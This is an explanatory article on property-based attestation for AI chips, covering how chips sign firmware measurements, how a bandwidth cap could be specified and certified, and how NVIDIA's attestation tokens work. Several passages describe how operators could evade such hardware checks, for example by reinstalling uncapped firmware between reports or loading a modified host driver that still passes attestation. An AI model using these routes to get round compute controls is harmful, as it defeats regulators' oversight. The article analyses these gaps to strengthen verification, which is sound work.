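# Property-based attestation of AI chips

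## How a chip reports its software, and why one might certify properties instead

Property-based attestation lets a computer prove to a remote party that its software behaves in a required way, without disclosing exactly which software it runs. It is a variant of remote attestation, in which a device sends a signed report of its own state. An ordinary report identifies the exact version of every measured component, while a property-based report discloses only a certified statement about behaviour, such as "this chip runs approved firmware with the bandwidth cap enabled" (the cap limits how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips).

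In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble's *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* proposed property-based attestation for personal computers, which manufacturers had begun to fit with a security chip that could report what software the machine had started. The idea is now relevant to AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, because governments regulate AI partly through computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who train general-purpose models with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that rules on training rely on figures that developers report themselves. Export controls depend on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, but provide no way to do so. A trustworthy account of each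 chip's firmware and settings would fill part of that gap. However, operators may have good reasons not to disclose all of those details, and Ansari lists privacy-preserving verification among the mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the standard governance would need.

### Firmware, hashes and signatures

Firmware is the low-level software, stored inside a device, that controls how the hardware operates. The usual definition in the *firmware* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary is programs and data that cannot be rewritten while they run. Vendors replace firmware between runs by issuing updates. A vendor that wanted to cap the speed of a chip's links to neighbouring chips would probably do so in firmware, or in settings that the firmware reads at start-up.

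A hash function computes a short string of bits, called the hash or digest, from a file of any length. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard* specifies functions with digests of 160 to 512 bits and describes them as secure because nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to a matching file, or find two different files with the same digest. Changing one character of the firmware produces an unrelated digest, so two parties can confirm that they hold the same firmware by comparing a few dozen bytes. However, a hash does little to conceal a published program, because anyone with copies of a vendor's releases can hash each one and look for a match.

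A digital signature shows who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes a scheme in which the signer keeps a private key secret and shares a corresponding public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. For attestation, the private key sits in the chip's hardware, and the manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A recipient can also show the signature to a third party later, so a signed report can serve as evidence in a dispute.

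### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary for attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023. It defines roles rather than products, and one company can hold several roles at once.

| Role | What it does | Likely holder for an AI chip |
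|---|---|---|
| Attester | Measures its own software and signs a report | The chip |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect from approved firmware | The manufacturer, as author of the firmware |
| Verifier | Checks the report and issues a result | The manufacturer, a cloud operator or an independent service |
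| Relying party | Acts on the result | A regulator, or a customer |

When the chip powers up, a small program in read-only memory hashes the next piece of firmware before handing control to it, and stores the hash where later code cannot alter it. That firmware then hashes the next piece, and so on up the stack. Each hash is called a measurement, and the full set is the chip's configuration. Each layer measures the next before running it, because a tampered program could supply a false hash of itself. The chip must also hash its settings. If it omits the one that switches on the bandwidth cap, the report will not show whether the cap is on.

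Next the verifier sends the chip a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once. Without the nonce, an operator could record an honest report on Monday, install different firmware on Tuesday and replay the recording. The chip joins the nonce $r$ to its configuration $S_0$ and signs both with its private key:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk_{\text{chip}};\ S_0, r)$$

Birkholz and colleagues explain that a fresh nonce proves only that the chip signed after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurements may date from a start-up long before. Sadeghi and Stüble add that the scheme assumes nobody changes the software in memory after the device has measured it. They thought this was hard to guarantee on the operating systems of the day, because an attacker could exploit a bug in a running program whose start-up hash was correct.

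*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a verifier checks a report from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match a reference value the verifier trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. Even if the report passes these checks, its reliability depends on how well the hardware is designed, how current the reference list is, and how well the vendor manages its attestation infrastructure.

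If the checks pass, the verifier signs a result, which may be a simple yes or a longer set of claims. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for the result to reach the relying party. In the passport model, the chip collects the result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the chip gives its report to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier for checking. The choice affects secrecy because in the background-check model the relying party may be able to read the report, including the exact measurements.

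AI chips can already do much of this. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system built on NVIDIA's H100, a chip that measures and attests its start-up code and firmware. NVIDIA also runs a service that checks such reports. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a set of security controls that covers AI chips holding model weights. It calls for chips to sign their start-up measurements with hardware-protected keys, so that a remote party can check the measurements without trusting the host computer.

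### The 2004 case against reporting exact configurations

Sadeghi and Stüble wrote during a public argument over trusted computing, an industry programme to put security chips into ordinary PCs. Their objections start with the recipient of the report, such as a film distributor that wants to release a film only to computers that will enforce its copying rules. To decide which hashes to accept, the distributor would have to examine every operating system at every patch level, so in practice it will accept a few mainstream configurations and reject the rest. Linux users would lose access even if their machines enforced the rules equally well, and large vendors could deliberately use the mechanism to keep rivals out.

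The number of possible configurations makes this worse. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, observe that users may apply any subset of a program's patches in any order, so the number of possible binaries grows exponentially with the number of patches. Ten independent patches allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, even if the order makes no difference. The recipient's list of approved software falls out of date, and owners may delay security patches for fear that the patched software won't be on the list.

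Every update also changes the hash, even if it leaves the relevant behaviour unchanged. The patched device cannot pass attestation until the verifier adopts a new reference value. The problem is clearest with sealing, which encrypts data so that the security chip releases it only under one exact configuration. After a routine patch, the owner could lose access to the sealed data.

An exact report also helps attackers, since anyone who receives or observes it learns the machine's hardware and software without probing for them. Birkholz and colleagues give the same warning almost twenty years later, noting that an attacker who knows a device runs weak firmware can target it more effectively.

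A more basic complaint than these practical ones is that a hash identifies a program but carries no information about what the program does. Haldar and colleagues point out that attestation certifies which executable is running, and that any assurance about its behaviour rests on trust in the vendor. Sadeghi and Stüble reach the same point by observing that the recipient of a report rarely cares about the configuration itself. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, credits them with the point and works out where it matters today. If a program's source code is public and anyone can reproduce the build, a verifier can compile the code, compute the hash and know what the hash stands for. If the code is proprietary and outsiders cannot inspect it, the verifier gets a hash from the developer and can confirm only that a program with that hash is running.

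Some of these arguments apply to AI chips better than others. A chip vendor normally writes the firmware for its own products and releases it in sequence, so AI chips are closer to cash machines, for which Haldar and colleagues think an approved list is tractable. A regulator has to discriminate between firmware that enforces a rule and firmware that does not, so the concern would be discrimination by the regulator or a customer for some unrelated reason. The argument about attackers seems at least as strong as it was in 2004, because exact reports from a large fleet, gathered in one regulator's database, amount to a list of which machines have which known flaws. The regulator also wants to know how the firmware behaves, which the hash of a proprietary program does not establish.

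### Attesting a property

The alternative that Sadeghi and Stüble offer is to attest the property itself. By a property they mean some aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to a requirement, for instance that it strictly separates running programs from one another. Many configurations may provide the same property. Property-based attestation is then a procedure that convinces a relying party that a device's current configuration $S_0$ provides a property $P$:

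$$S_0 \in \{S : S \text{ provides } P\}$$

In the 2004 version, the relying party should learn nothing else about $S_0$. Later authors use the term more loosely. Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a verifier that receives the exact measurement and checks whether it is among the reference values that a trusted authority has supplied for the property. This verifier does not have to assess the software's behaviour itself, but it still learns the version. To hide the version from the relying party, the verifier can pass on only the verdict, or the device can prove cryptographically that its measurement is on the list without revealing which entry it is.

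Ideally a device would work out its own properties. Sadeghi and Stüble judged this difficult, if not impossible, and noted that even the parties demanding properties could not yet specify them formally. Haldar and colleagues tried a version of it in which a trusted virtual machine runs a program under its full control, analyses or monitors it, and attests the findings. Their method depends on portable code such as Java bytecode, which keeps enough of the program's structure for analysis; they consider native machine code too low-level. Chip firmware is normally native code, so their method is of little use for it in its current form.

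Sadeghi and Stüble therefore replace the automatic derivation with an outside examiner. A trusted third party, the certifier, evaluates a configuration $S'$ in advance and, if satisfied that it provides the property $P'$, signs a property certificate:

$$\mathrm{cert}(sk_{\text{certifier}};\ S', P')$$

In their simplest design, the security chip receives the property $P$ that the relying party wants, the public key of a certifier the relying party trusts, a property certificate and a nonce $r$. It checks the certificate's signature, then checks that the certified property $P'$ equals $P$ and that the certified configuration $S'$ equals the configuration $S_0$ it measured at start-up. If all the checks pass, it signs and sends $(P, r)$, so the measurement never leaves the device. This design needs new hardware functions. Other designs in the same paper move the work to a translator, which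 is separate software or an online service that turns measurements into statements about properties. Soon afterwards, Bechtold compared the two 2004 proposals in *Property-based Remote Attestation* and thought the certificate approach was easier to implement and useful for a wider range of applications than the virtual machine.

The 2004 paper also lists eight requirements for an ideal scheme. The first, security, means that the device attests only configurations that a certifier has approved. Accountability means that others can detect misconduct by the certifier, which everyone has to trust. Revocability lets the certifier withdraw approval, for instance after someone breaks the security chip. A new bug that undermines a certified property creates the same need, and Sadeghi and Stüble call short expiry dates a simple but unsatisfying remedy. Non-discrimination means that the relying party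 can neither favour particular configurations nor learn which one a device has.

The other four are unlinkability (nobody can connect two attestations by the same device), continued access to sealed data after an update that preserves the property, the user's control over which properties to attest, and low added complexity. A regulator may not want unlinkability, because one compliant chip could report twice and the regulator could not confirm that every chip on its register had reported.

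Accountability and non-discrimination also conflict. To achieve complete non-discrimination, Sadeghi and Stüble would let the certifier keep its list of approved configurations secret, because a relying party that could read the list might refuse any property whose list includes a configuration it dislikes. But secrecy prevents outsiders from spotting bad entries on the list.

A regulator that accepts a property in place of a version needs to know who certifies that the configuration has that property. With proprietary firmware, the regulator already depends on the vendor for reference values. A property certificate claims more than a hash does, and if the vendor is also the certifier, the regulator has only the vendor's word for the firmware's behaviour as well as its version. The regulator also needs to know who checks the certifier. Sadeghi and Stüble treat the certifier as fully trusted,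 meaning that it could violate the security requirements of both sides, and they describe detecting its misconduct only as desirable.

Certifying properties also means the regulator no longer sees which build each chip runs. If a researcher finds that a certified build fails to enforce the bandwidth cap under some conditions, a regulator with exact reports could look up the affected chips the same day. With only property results, it has to wait for the certifier to revoke the certificate, and it may never learn how many chips ran the faulty build.

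## Turning "bandwidth cap enabled" into a statement that can be checked

"Bandwidth cap enabled" is too vague for a certifier to sign. The cap might be 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or 40. It might apply to all the chip's connections or only to its links with neighbouring chips, and the operator might be able to switch it off once the chip is running. The United States has already had to settle some of these points in law, because for about a year its export controls depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips.

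### The A800 and the H800

In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it met two tests. It had to "have or [be] programmable to have" a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, summed over all inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding only traffic with volatile memory. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, also had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores $300 \times 16 = 4{,}800$.

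A manufacturer could therefore take a chip outside the rule by slowing its links without slowing its arithmetic. NVIDIA did this with the A100, which exchanged data with other chips at 600 GB/s. The A800, a version it began selling in China that November, exchanged data at 400 GB/s. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, NVIDIA said that the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The claim about programming matters because a chip shipped at 400 GB/s would still have counted as reaching the rule's transfer-rate threshold if software could raise it to 600 GB/s.

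The H800 followed in 2023 as the counterpart of the newer H100. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported that NVIDIA declined to disclose the exact differences, and put the new link speed at around 300 GB/s. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on these chips, and its paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives a better figure of 400 GB/s, down from 900 GB/s.

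The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended the exemption by deleting the paragraph that contained the bandwidth test, effective November 2023. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, officials kept a threshold for processing performance, added one for performance density, and restricted any chip that exceeded either, so slower links no longer exempted a chip. The bureau explained that some chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI.

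DeepSeek's later experience lends some support to the bureau's view. Its engineers fitted each server of eight H800s with eight fast network cards to make up for the slower links. During training they avoided tensor parallelism, which splits a model across chips and needs very fast links. They also designed the model so that each token (a fragment of text) went to at most four servers, which reduced traffic between servers. None of this broke the cap. A bandwidth property can be true of every chip in a data centre and still fail to prevent the training run that the regulator wanted to stop, and a certifier can't correct a badly chosen property. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing.

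### Writing the property out

The cap must specify a unit and whether it counts traffic in one direction or both. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the bandwidth of the H800's links as 400 GB/s in one paragraph, counting both directions, and 200 GB/s in another, counting one. It gives 900 GB/s for both the H100 and the newer GB200, but the H100 figure counts both directions and the GB200 figure counts one. The "400G" network cards it describes each carry 400 gigabits per second, which is 50 gigabytes. The property must also state whether it limits the advertised rate or the rate at which data actually moves, since only about 160 GB/s of the H800's one-way 200 GB/s is achievable in practice. The 2022 export rule used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, which is easy to look up but isn't a measurement of any particular chip.

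The statement must also specify which links the cap covers. The A800 and H800 had slower NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between its chips, but a chip also has a PCIe connection to its host computer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that an operator could send data over PCIe to the host and on to other chips, with some loss of performance. A cap on NVLink alone would permit this. A cap on all inputs and outputs, as in the 2022 rule, would count this traffic, but it might also slow ordinary work such as loading data.

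Proposals differ most on who may change the cap. In *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposes letting the exporter update the limits so that policy can keep pace with new training methods. O'Gara and colleagues describe a cap that changes only with authorisation from a trusted party such as a regulator. The chip would check the cap periodically and restrict its communication if the trusted party had lowered the limit. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues consider a range of rule-setters, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. If the cap is adjustable, the statement has to give the limit in force and identify whose authorisation can raise it, since an attacker who can forge that authorisation can raise the cap without modifying the firmware.

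The property must also specify the period it covers. A start-up measurement can support a claim about the whole period until the next reset only if nothing can alter the cap in between. It can't support a claim about a month, because the operator could reset the chip during that time. A chip could report capped firmware on two successive Mondays even if the operator had restarted it with uncapped firmware on Tuesday and restored the capped version on Sunday. One remedy is for the chip to include in every report a count of its resets that the operator cannot turn back.

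Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a breach. A limit on the average rate over an hour would allow long bursts at full speed, and a limit on every nanosecond would be hard to test. There also has to be a rule for chips that never report, because they might be broken, in storage or running something else. Lawmakers can overlook such rules. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification for advanced AI chips, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Pass the Chip Security Act*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the draft does not specify how to verify location once someone has compromised the chip's trusted execution environment, or what happens to users who fake the signals.

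With these choices made, an invented version of the property might read as follows:

> From the end of start-up until the next reset, the chip exchanges no more than 400 GB/s with other AI chips over its direct links. The limit applies to total traffic in both directions across all these links, averaged over any millisecond. Nobody can raise it before the next reset.

If $B(t)$ is the number of bytes that cross those links in the millisecond starting at time $t$, the limit is

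$$\frac{B(t)}{0.001\ \text{s}} \le 400\ \text{GB/s} \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between the end of start-up and the next reset,}$$

or 400 megabytes in any one millisecond. This version leaves out PCIe and network cards, so traffic that takes those routes would not be a breach. A certifier can now test firmware against it, and can also turn down firmware whose cap fails on one point, such as a limit that applies separately in each direction.

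### Where the cap lives

The same cap can sit in several places, and its location determines what the chip has to measure.

Fuses are microscopic connections that the manufacturer can burn out and software cannot restore. If burnt fuses directly disable part of the link circuitry, the cap holds regardless of which firmware the chip runs. The verifier then needs proof only that the chip is the capped model, and the manufacturer can state the model in the certificate for the chip's key. If firmware instead reads the fuses and sets the link speed accordingly, the cap also depends on the firmware, so the attestation report must cover both the fuses and the firmware. NVIDIA's statement about the A800 is consistent with a cap set by fuses, but it doesn't identify the mechanism.

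A cap in the boot firmware is the simplest case for ordinary attestation, because the chip hashes that firmware before running it. However, the operator may be able to install an older build without a cap. CNAS notes that NVIDIA's data-centre chips already verify their firmware and resist rollback to old versions, but that these protections would probably not hold against someone with physical access to the chip.

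The driver, the program through which the host computer operates the chip, may load some firmware after the chip has started. If this firmware controls the links, a report of the boot measurements alone will be identical with and without the cap. The chip therefore has to hash the firmware each time the driver loads or reloads it.

The cap may also be a setting that the firmware reads, in which case the chip must report the setting's value as well as the firmware's hash. The chip must also report whether the setting is locked, because an unlocked setting could change right after the chip signs the report. When a setting is locked, the hardware or firmware rejects any change until the next reset.

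Enforcement could also happen outside the chip. O'Gara and colleagues consider the software that manages a cluster, which has good information about how the machines are connected but may be easy to tamper with. They also consider network switches, which detect only the devices attached to them. Neither would appear in the chip's own measurements, so a regulator relying on a switch would need an attestation from that switch. Another option is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and give the decryption keys only to permitted neighbours. This controls which chips can work together but does not by itself limit how fast they exchange data.

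### Properties of the chip and properties of its work

A bandwidth cap is a property of the chip's configuration, and it holds whether the chip is training a model, running one or sitting idle. Regulators also want to know about the work the chip does, such as how much computing went into a model or which data its developer used. Petrie and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of verification and suggest that one could sometimes replace the other. For example, an owner that proved its chips formed only small clusters, with little bandwidth to the outside, might not have to prove in detail what it ran on them.

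Between them, O’Gara and colleagues, Petrie and colleagues, CNAS and Ansari cover most of the properties that governance proposals ask for:

| Property | Evidence the chip would supply | Fixed at start-up, or dependent on running state? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved firmware, protected against rollback | Firmware measurements | Fixed, except for firmware that the driver loads later |
| Bandwidth cap | Firmware measurements, the cap's value and its lock | Fixed if built in or locked; otherwise running state |
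| Fast communication only within a set group of chips | The permitted list and the identities of connected chips | The list can be fixed; the connections are running state |
| Location | Signed replies to timed messages | Running state |
| Valid operating licence | The licence and its remaining allowance | Running state |
| Amount of computing performed | A count of operations | Running state |
| Type of work, training data, safety tests | Activity records, or hashes of inputs and results | Running state, and specific to a job |

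A list of approved measurements suits only properties that are fixed at start-up. A chip's location, for example, can't be read from a firmware hash. Instead, a server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 km away. A certifier could approve the code that answers the messages, but the timing would have to be fresh. Counts of how much computation a chip has done also need fresh measurements. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations and NVLink traffic, but considers them weak evidence if the operator is dishonest, because firmware interfaces can access them and they were designed for debugging.

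PAL\*M, a 2026 system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, attests work such as fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). It runs inside a virtual machine that Intel's TDX technology isolates from the host computer, and it runs heavy calculations on an H100. The person requesting the work supplies a nonce. To fine-tune a model, PAL\*M hashes the model, the dataset and the training settings, does the training, and hashes the new model. It then puts the name of the operation, the nonce and all the hashes in a report with a measurement of the virtual machine, which Intel's attestation software signs. The evidence also includes the H100's attestation token, which covers its driver, firmware and other settings. A verifier with suitable reference values can conclude that a known program made the new model from particular inputs, without receiving the model or the data.

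Large datasets complicate this, because they stay on a disk that the host controls, and the host could alter a record after PAL\*M had hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment of use. Training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes together, modulo a large prime $q$:

$$H = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod q$$

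Here $d_i$ is record number $i$, and $\|$ joins the record to its number. Multiplication gives the same product in any order, so the number is included to detect a host that supplies one record in place of another.

The cost depends heavily on the operation. In these results from Chantasantitam and colleagues, the comparison is the same isolated virtual machine without PAL\*M's measurements, so the figures exclude the cost of TDX itself:

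| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Overhead, as a share of the longer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, dataset in memory | 401.60 min | 401.65 min | 0.014% |
| Training GPT-2, dataset on disk | 401.20 min | 425.03 min | 5.61% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, dataset on disk | 258.07 min | 261.74 min | 1.40% |
| Calculating statistics of a dataset on disk | 331.73 min | 576.97 min | 42.50% |
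| A 50-question session with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.02 s | 256.19 s | 11.39% |
| A single question to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.54 s | 43.31 s | 66.43% |

The abstract puts the overhead at less than 11% for common operations, which is slightly too low given the session result. Producing the signed evidence takes about a second. Most of the extra time goes on hashing, which takes about 27 seconds for the single question and roughly 2.5 milliseconds per record for datasets on disk. The overhead matters little in a long training run, but it nearly triples the time for one question.

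PAL\*M's prototype uses one H100. PAL\*M leaves proofs of training across many machines to future work and excludes physical attacks on the hardware. Its evidence also covers only the jobs that someone asked it to attest, so an operator could attest a harmless job for a regulator and run another one elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues would deal with this by checking that the reported jobs and idle time account for all the computing the chips could have done, leaving no room for a hidden job. A bandwidth cap needs no such accounting because it applies to every job on the chip.

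### An invented fleet with six firmware builds

In a hypothetical example, an operator has 100,000 AI chips, and a regulator requires each of them to satisfy the 400 GB/s property above. The vendor has released six firmware builds. Each has a security version number (SVN), a counter that the vendor raises when an update fixes a security flaw it considers important.

| Build | Behaviour | SVN | Chips running it |
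|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always caps bandwidth at 400 GB/s | 3 | 10,000 |
| B | Always caps bandwidth at 400 GB/s | 3 | 20,000 |
| C | Always caps bandwidth at 400 GB/s | 4 | 30,000 |
| D | Always caps bandwidth at 400 GB/s | 4 | 25,000 |
| E | Caps bandwidth at 400 GB/s only if a setting is locked | 4 | 15,000, all locked |
| F | Has no cap | 4 | None |

The certifier signs a property certificate for each of builds A to D. It also signs one for build E, but only in combination with the locked setting. If $P$ is the property, the certified list has five configurations:

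$$L_P = \{S_A,\ S_B,\ S_C,\ S_D,\ S_{E,\text{locked}}\}$$

Every chip in the fleet is on the list, so the regulator gets the same result from all 100,000 property reports. Exact reports would also show that 30,000 chips run the two builds with the lower SVN.

If the certifier listed the hash of build E's firmware and ignored the setting, a chip with the setting unlocked would pass, and the operator could then remove the cap while the chip was running. If the list also covers the setting, that chip fails. But a chip running build F would produce the same failure, and the regulator could not tell from the property result alone whether a technician had forgotten to lock a setting or someone had installed firmware with no cap.

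## What AI accelerators measure today and what their verifiers conclude

NVIDIA's data-centre chips can already prove to an outsider that they run genuine NVIDIA firmware. However, the attestation result has no entry for a bandwidth cap, and it normally includes the exact firmware version, which property-based attestation aims to hide.

### From the chip to a signed token

To attest an NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU), software on the host computer passes a nonce to the NVIDIA driver, which requests a signed report from a processor inside the GPU. According to NVIDIA, the measurements cover the fixed hardware settings, the start-up firmware (VBIOS), the hardware's state at start-up, some states that change while the GPU runs, the low-level code the driver loads onto the GPU, and some signed proprietary data.

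The verifier compares these measurements with reference values. NVIDIA generates the values when it builds each driver and VBIOS, and publishes them in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier needs one manifest for the GPU's driver version and another for its VBIOS version, so it has to learn both versions first. If either version has no matching manifest, attestation fails, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*.

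The manifests are public. A page on the IETF wiki shows how to download a list of them, with names such as `NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05`, which ends in the exact driver version. So raw measurements probably do little to conceal which versions a GPU is running.

A customer can run the checks itself or send the report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service. NRAS checks the signature, nonce and measurements as usual. It also checks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the GPU's certificates and whether the manifests have valid signatures. It then signs a token, a short file of named entries called claims.

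Verification still depends on NVIDIA when another company runs the verifier. Intel's Trust Authority service can attest a GPU together with the virtual machine that uses it, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) and issues no token if NRAS is down (Intel, 2026). Intel also offers a local verifier, which still gets its manifests and certificate checks from NVIDIA. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips would need at least 12,500 requests for each round of reports.

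### Verdicts and versions in the same token

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes version 3.0 of the token format, which contains an overall result for the request and up to 31 claims about each GPU. The claims most important to a regulator are below, with values from a sample token in Intel's documentation.

| Claim | Meaning | Sample value |
|---|---|---|
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | Whether the whole attestation succeeded | true |
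| `measres` | Whether the measurements match the manifests | success |
| `secboot` | Whether secure boot is on | true |
| `dbgstat` | Whether debugging facilities are on | disabled |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | Exact driver version | 590.48.01 |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | Exact VBIOS version | 97.00.D9.00.35 |
| `hwmodel` | Hardware model | GB100 |
| `ueid` | Identifier of the individual device | A 48-digit number |

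The secure boot and debugging claims are already close to properties in Sadeghi and Stüble's sense, since many firmware builds can satisfy both. Secure boot means the chip won't start firmware without a valid signature, and a chip with debugging turned off is harder to tamper with. But the same token also contains the exact versions and a number unique to the chip, even if the recipient wanted only the verdicts.

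The measurement match shows only that the GPU runs some release for which NVIDIA has published reference values. In the invented fleet, the vendor released all six builds, so a chip with build F, which has no cap, would get the same "success" as a chip with build A. A regulator could tell them apart only by looking up the VBIOS version.

The hardware model claim may not distinguish the H800, which was sold with a cap, from the uncapped H100. The sample gives the model as GB100, the name of the underlying design, while Intel's list of supported GPUs uses the product name, B200. The H800 and H100 share a design, so their hardware model claims would be identical if NVIDIA labels them in the same way.

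NVIDIA's format lets an operator withhold the versions by forwarding only part of the result. NVIDIA puts the overall result in one token and the details of each GPU in separate tokens, and the overall token contains only a digest of those details. If the operator forwarded the overall token alone, the regulator would learn that the GPUs passed, but not which versions they run or whether those versions have a cap. A recipient who knew or could guess every other field might still be able to work out the versions from the digest.

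NVIDIA already uses a pass-or-fail result in Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for owners of its chips. The service checks each GPU's integrity daily or on demand, and NRAS returns the result. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. The result goes to the owner, who already knows the versions. NVIDIA also learns which chip is being checked, because it collects each GPU's unique identity, according to the privacy notice for its attestation service.

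A failed attestation also needs interpretation, because it can happen without tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty memory by burning fuses that permanently disable the bad channels. This changes the GPU's measurements, and NVIDIA warned that attestation could then fail with certain driver versions. A regulator that treated every failure as a breach could wrongly accuse the owner of a repaired GPU.

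An early version of the NRAS token could list the measurements that did not match, with their actual and expected values, which would have helped to investigate such cases. The claims in version 3.0 reduce this list to success or failure. This protects the operator's details but makes it harder to distinguish a repair or an unlocked setting from forbidden firmware.

### A modified driver that passed attestation

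Attestation can pass with a modified NVIDIA driver, even though NVIDIA publishes a "driver" manifest and the token gives a driver version. A developer reported this on NVIDIA's forum in May 2025, in a thread called *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* For an unrelated experiment, the developer had modified the driver's kernel module, the part that runs inside the host's operating system. Attestation still passed with the modified module loaded.

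According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The kernel driver runs on the host's CPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly. The driver manifest therefore covers firmware that comes with the driver and runs on the GPU. A token containing "590.48.01" does not prove that the host runs an unmodified copy of that driver version.

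The developer concluded that the host would have to attest the kernel driver separately, for example with a Linux feature that measures files before use or one that checks a whole disk against a known hash. Composite attestation serves roughly this purpose by combining a report from the GPU with one from the virtual machine that controls it. Intel prefers composite attestation and warns that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete confidential-computing solution.

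This matters for any property that depends on code outside the measurements. If the kernel driver enforced the bandwidth cap by limiting how quickly programs could send data to other GPUs, the operator could compile a driver without the limit, and the GPU's measurements would not change. Even if a certifier had tested the original driver thoroughly and signed an accurate certificate, the attestation would not show that the certified driver was running.

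One option is to put the cap in firmware or fuses that the GPU measures. Another is to require a composite report and certify the GPU's firmware together with the software in the virtual machine. The property certificate would then cover far more code, and each operating-system patch could require a new certificate. The operator would also have to run its training jobs in attested virtual machines, which may be a larger demand than the cap itself.

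### Settings that the device signs but the reference file omits

Even when a device measures a setting, the verifier may have nothing to compare it with. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* shows this for a network card that connects servers in AI clusters. The card returns numbered measurements through SPDM, an industry protocol for querying the state of a device. The table gives the contents of each measurement and notes whether NVIDIA includes an expected value in the card's reference file. In version 1.3.0 the main entries are:

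| Number | Contents | Form | In the reference file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 11 | Two firmware images | Hashes | Yes |
| 3–6 | Firmware settings from NVIDIA and the equipment maker | Hashes | Yes |
| 9, 10 | Security version numbers | Readable numbers | Yes |
| 12 | Hardware configuration | Hash | Yes |
| 13 | Hardware configuration of the particular card | Hash | No |
| 14 | Use of debug tokens, now or since the last reset | Readable bits | Yes, with all bits clear |
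| 18 | Minimum security version numbers | Readable numbers | No |
| 50 | Configuration for debug tokens | Readable data | No |

The reference file omits entry 50, which includes a nonce and the card's own identifier, so no single expected value could fit every card. Entry 13 may vary in the same way. The file also omits the minimum security version numbers, which matter more to a regulator because such a minimum normally stops a device from going back to older firmware. A verifier that relied only on the file could confirm that a card runs recent firmware, but could not tell whether the operator can install an older build later. The card signs the omitted values, so a regulator could write its own rule for them.

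A verifier also cannot read the card's individual settings, because they arrive as four hashes, each computed over a block of settings. It can only check whether a whole block matches an expected value. If a bandwidth limit shared a block with ten unrelated on/off settings, the certifier might have to approve $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ hashes to cover every combination that leaves the limit in place. If the limit had its own readable entry, the verifier could check that it was 400 GB/s or less.

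Entry 14 is a good model for a cap because it covers both whether a debug token is in use now and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. The invented property likewise needs an entry recording whether anyone has raised the cap since the last reset. That entry would reveal an operator who removed the cap for a week and restored it just before a report.

NVIDIA has added to this table before. Version 1.1.0 reserved entry 14, version 1.2.0 assigned it to debug tokens, and version 1.3.0 added the minimum security version numbers. Adding a cap might therefore be an ordinary revision if the device already reliably records the limit. But NVIDIA would define the entry and also supplies the reference values. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that NVIDIA acts as both endorser and reference value provider for its networking products.

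### A standard format for verdicts

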